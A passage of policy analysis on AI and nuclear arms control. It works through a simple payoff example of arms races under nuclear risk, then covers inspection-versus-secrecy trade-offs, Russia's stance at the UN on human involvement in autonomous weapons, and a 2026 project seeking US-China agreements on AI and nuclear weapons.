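A state that expects to win a race has less reason to accept limits. Suppose two states compete over influence worth 100, and the leader expects to end up with 60 after spending 5 on the race. The race is worth 55 to the leader, while an agreement to split the influence equally would give it 50, so it refuses. If it thinks the race adds a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 1,000, the race is worth only 35 and it should agree. The two options are equal when the added risk is 0.5 percent, and no government can measure the risk that precisely.

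The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. A state with few decoys would rather keep its rival unsure which launchers are real, because that uncertainty may discourage an attack. But uncertainty can also lead a rival to assume the worst and build more weapons. Secrecy about how a state tests its warning software or whether a person must approve a launch is harder to justify than secrecy about the locations of launchers and submarines, which clearly helps protect them.

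Russia objects more to international rules on AI than to human control itself. Su and colleagues report that Russia told the UN it was inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement" in autonomous weapons, and that it considers talk of AI governance frameworks premature. Yet the commander of its missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Some states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They worry that a pledge of human control makes nuclear use look legitimate as long as a person orders it.

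Perry World House began a project in 2026 to look for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that the United States and China might both accept. The center doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three large nuclear powers, and hopes that concern about AI will lead to progress where talks on warheads have stalled. The September agreement supports that hope somewhat, because the United States and China agreed on an AI channel in a year when the United States and Russia failed to replace New START. But the channel requires very little of either government, so it is weak evidence that they would accept limits on interceptors or submarine operations.
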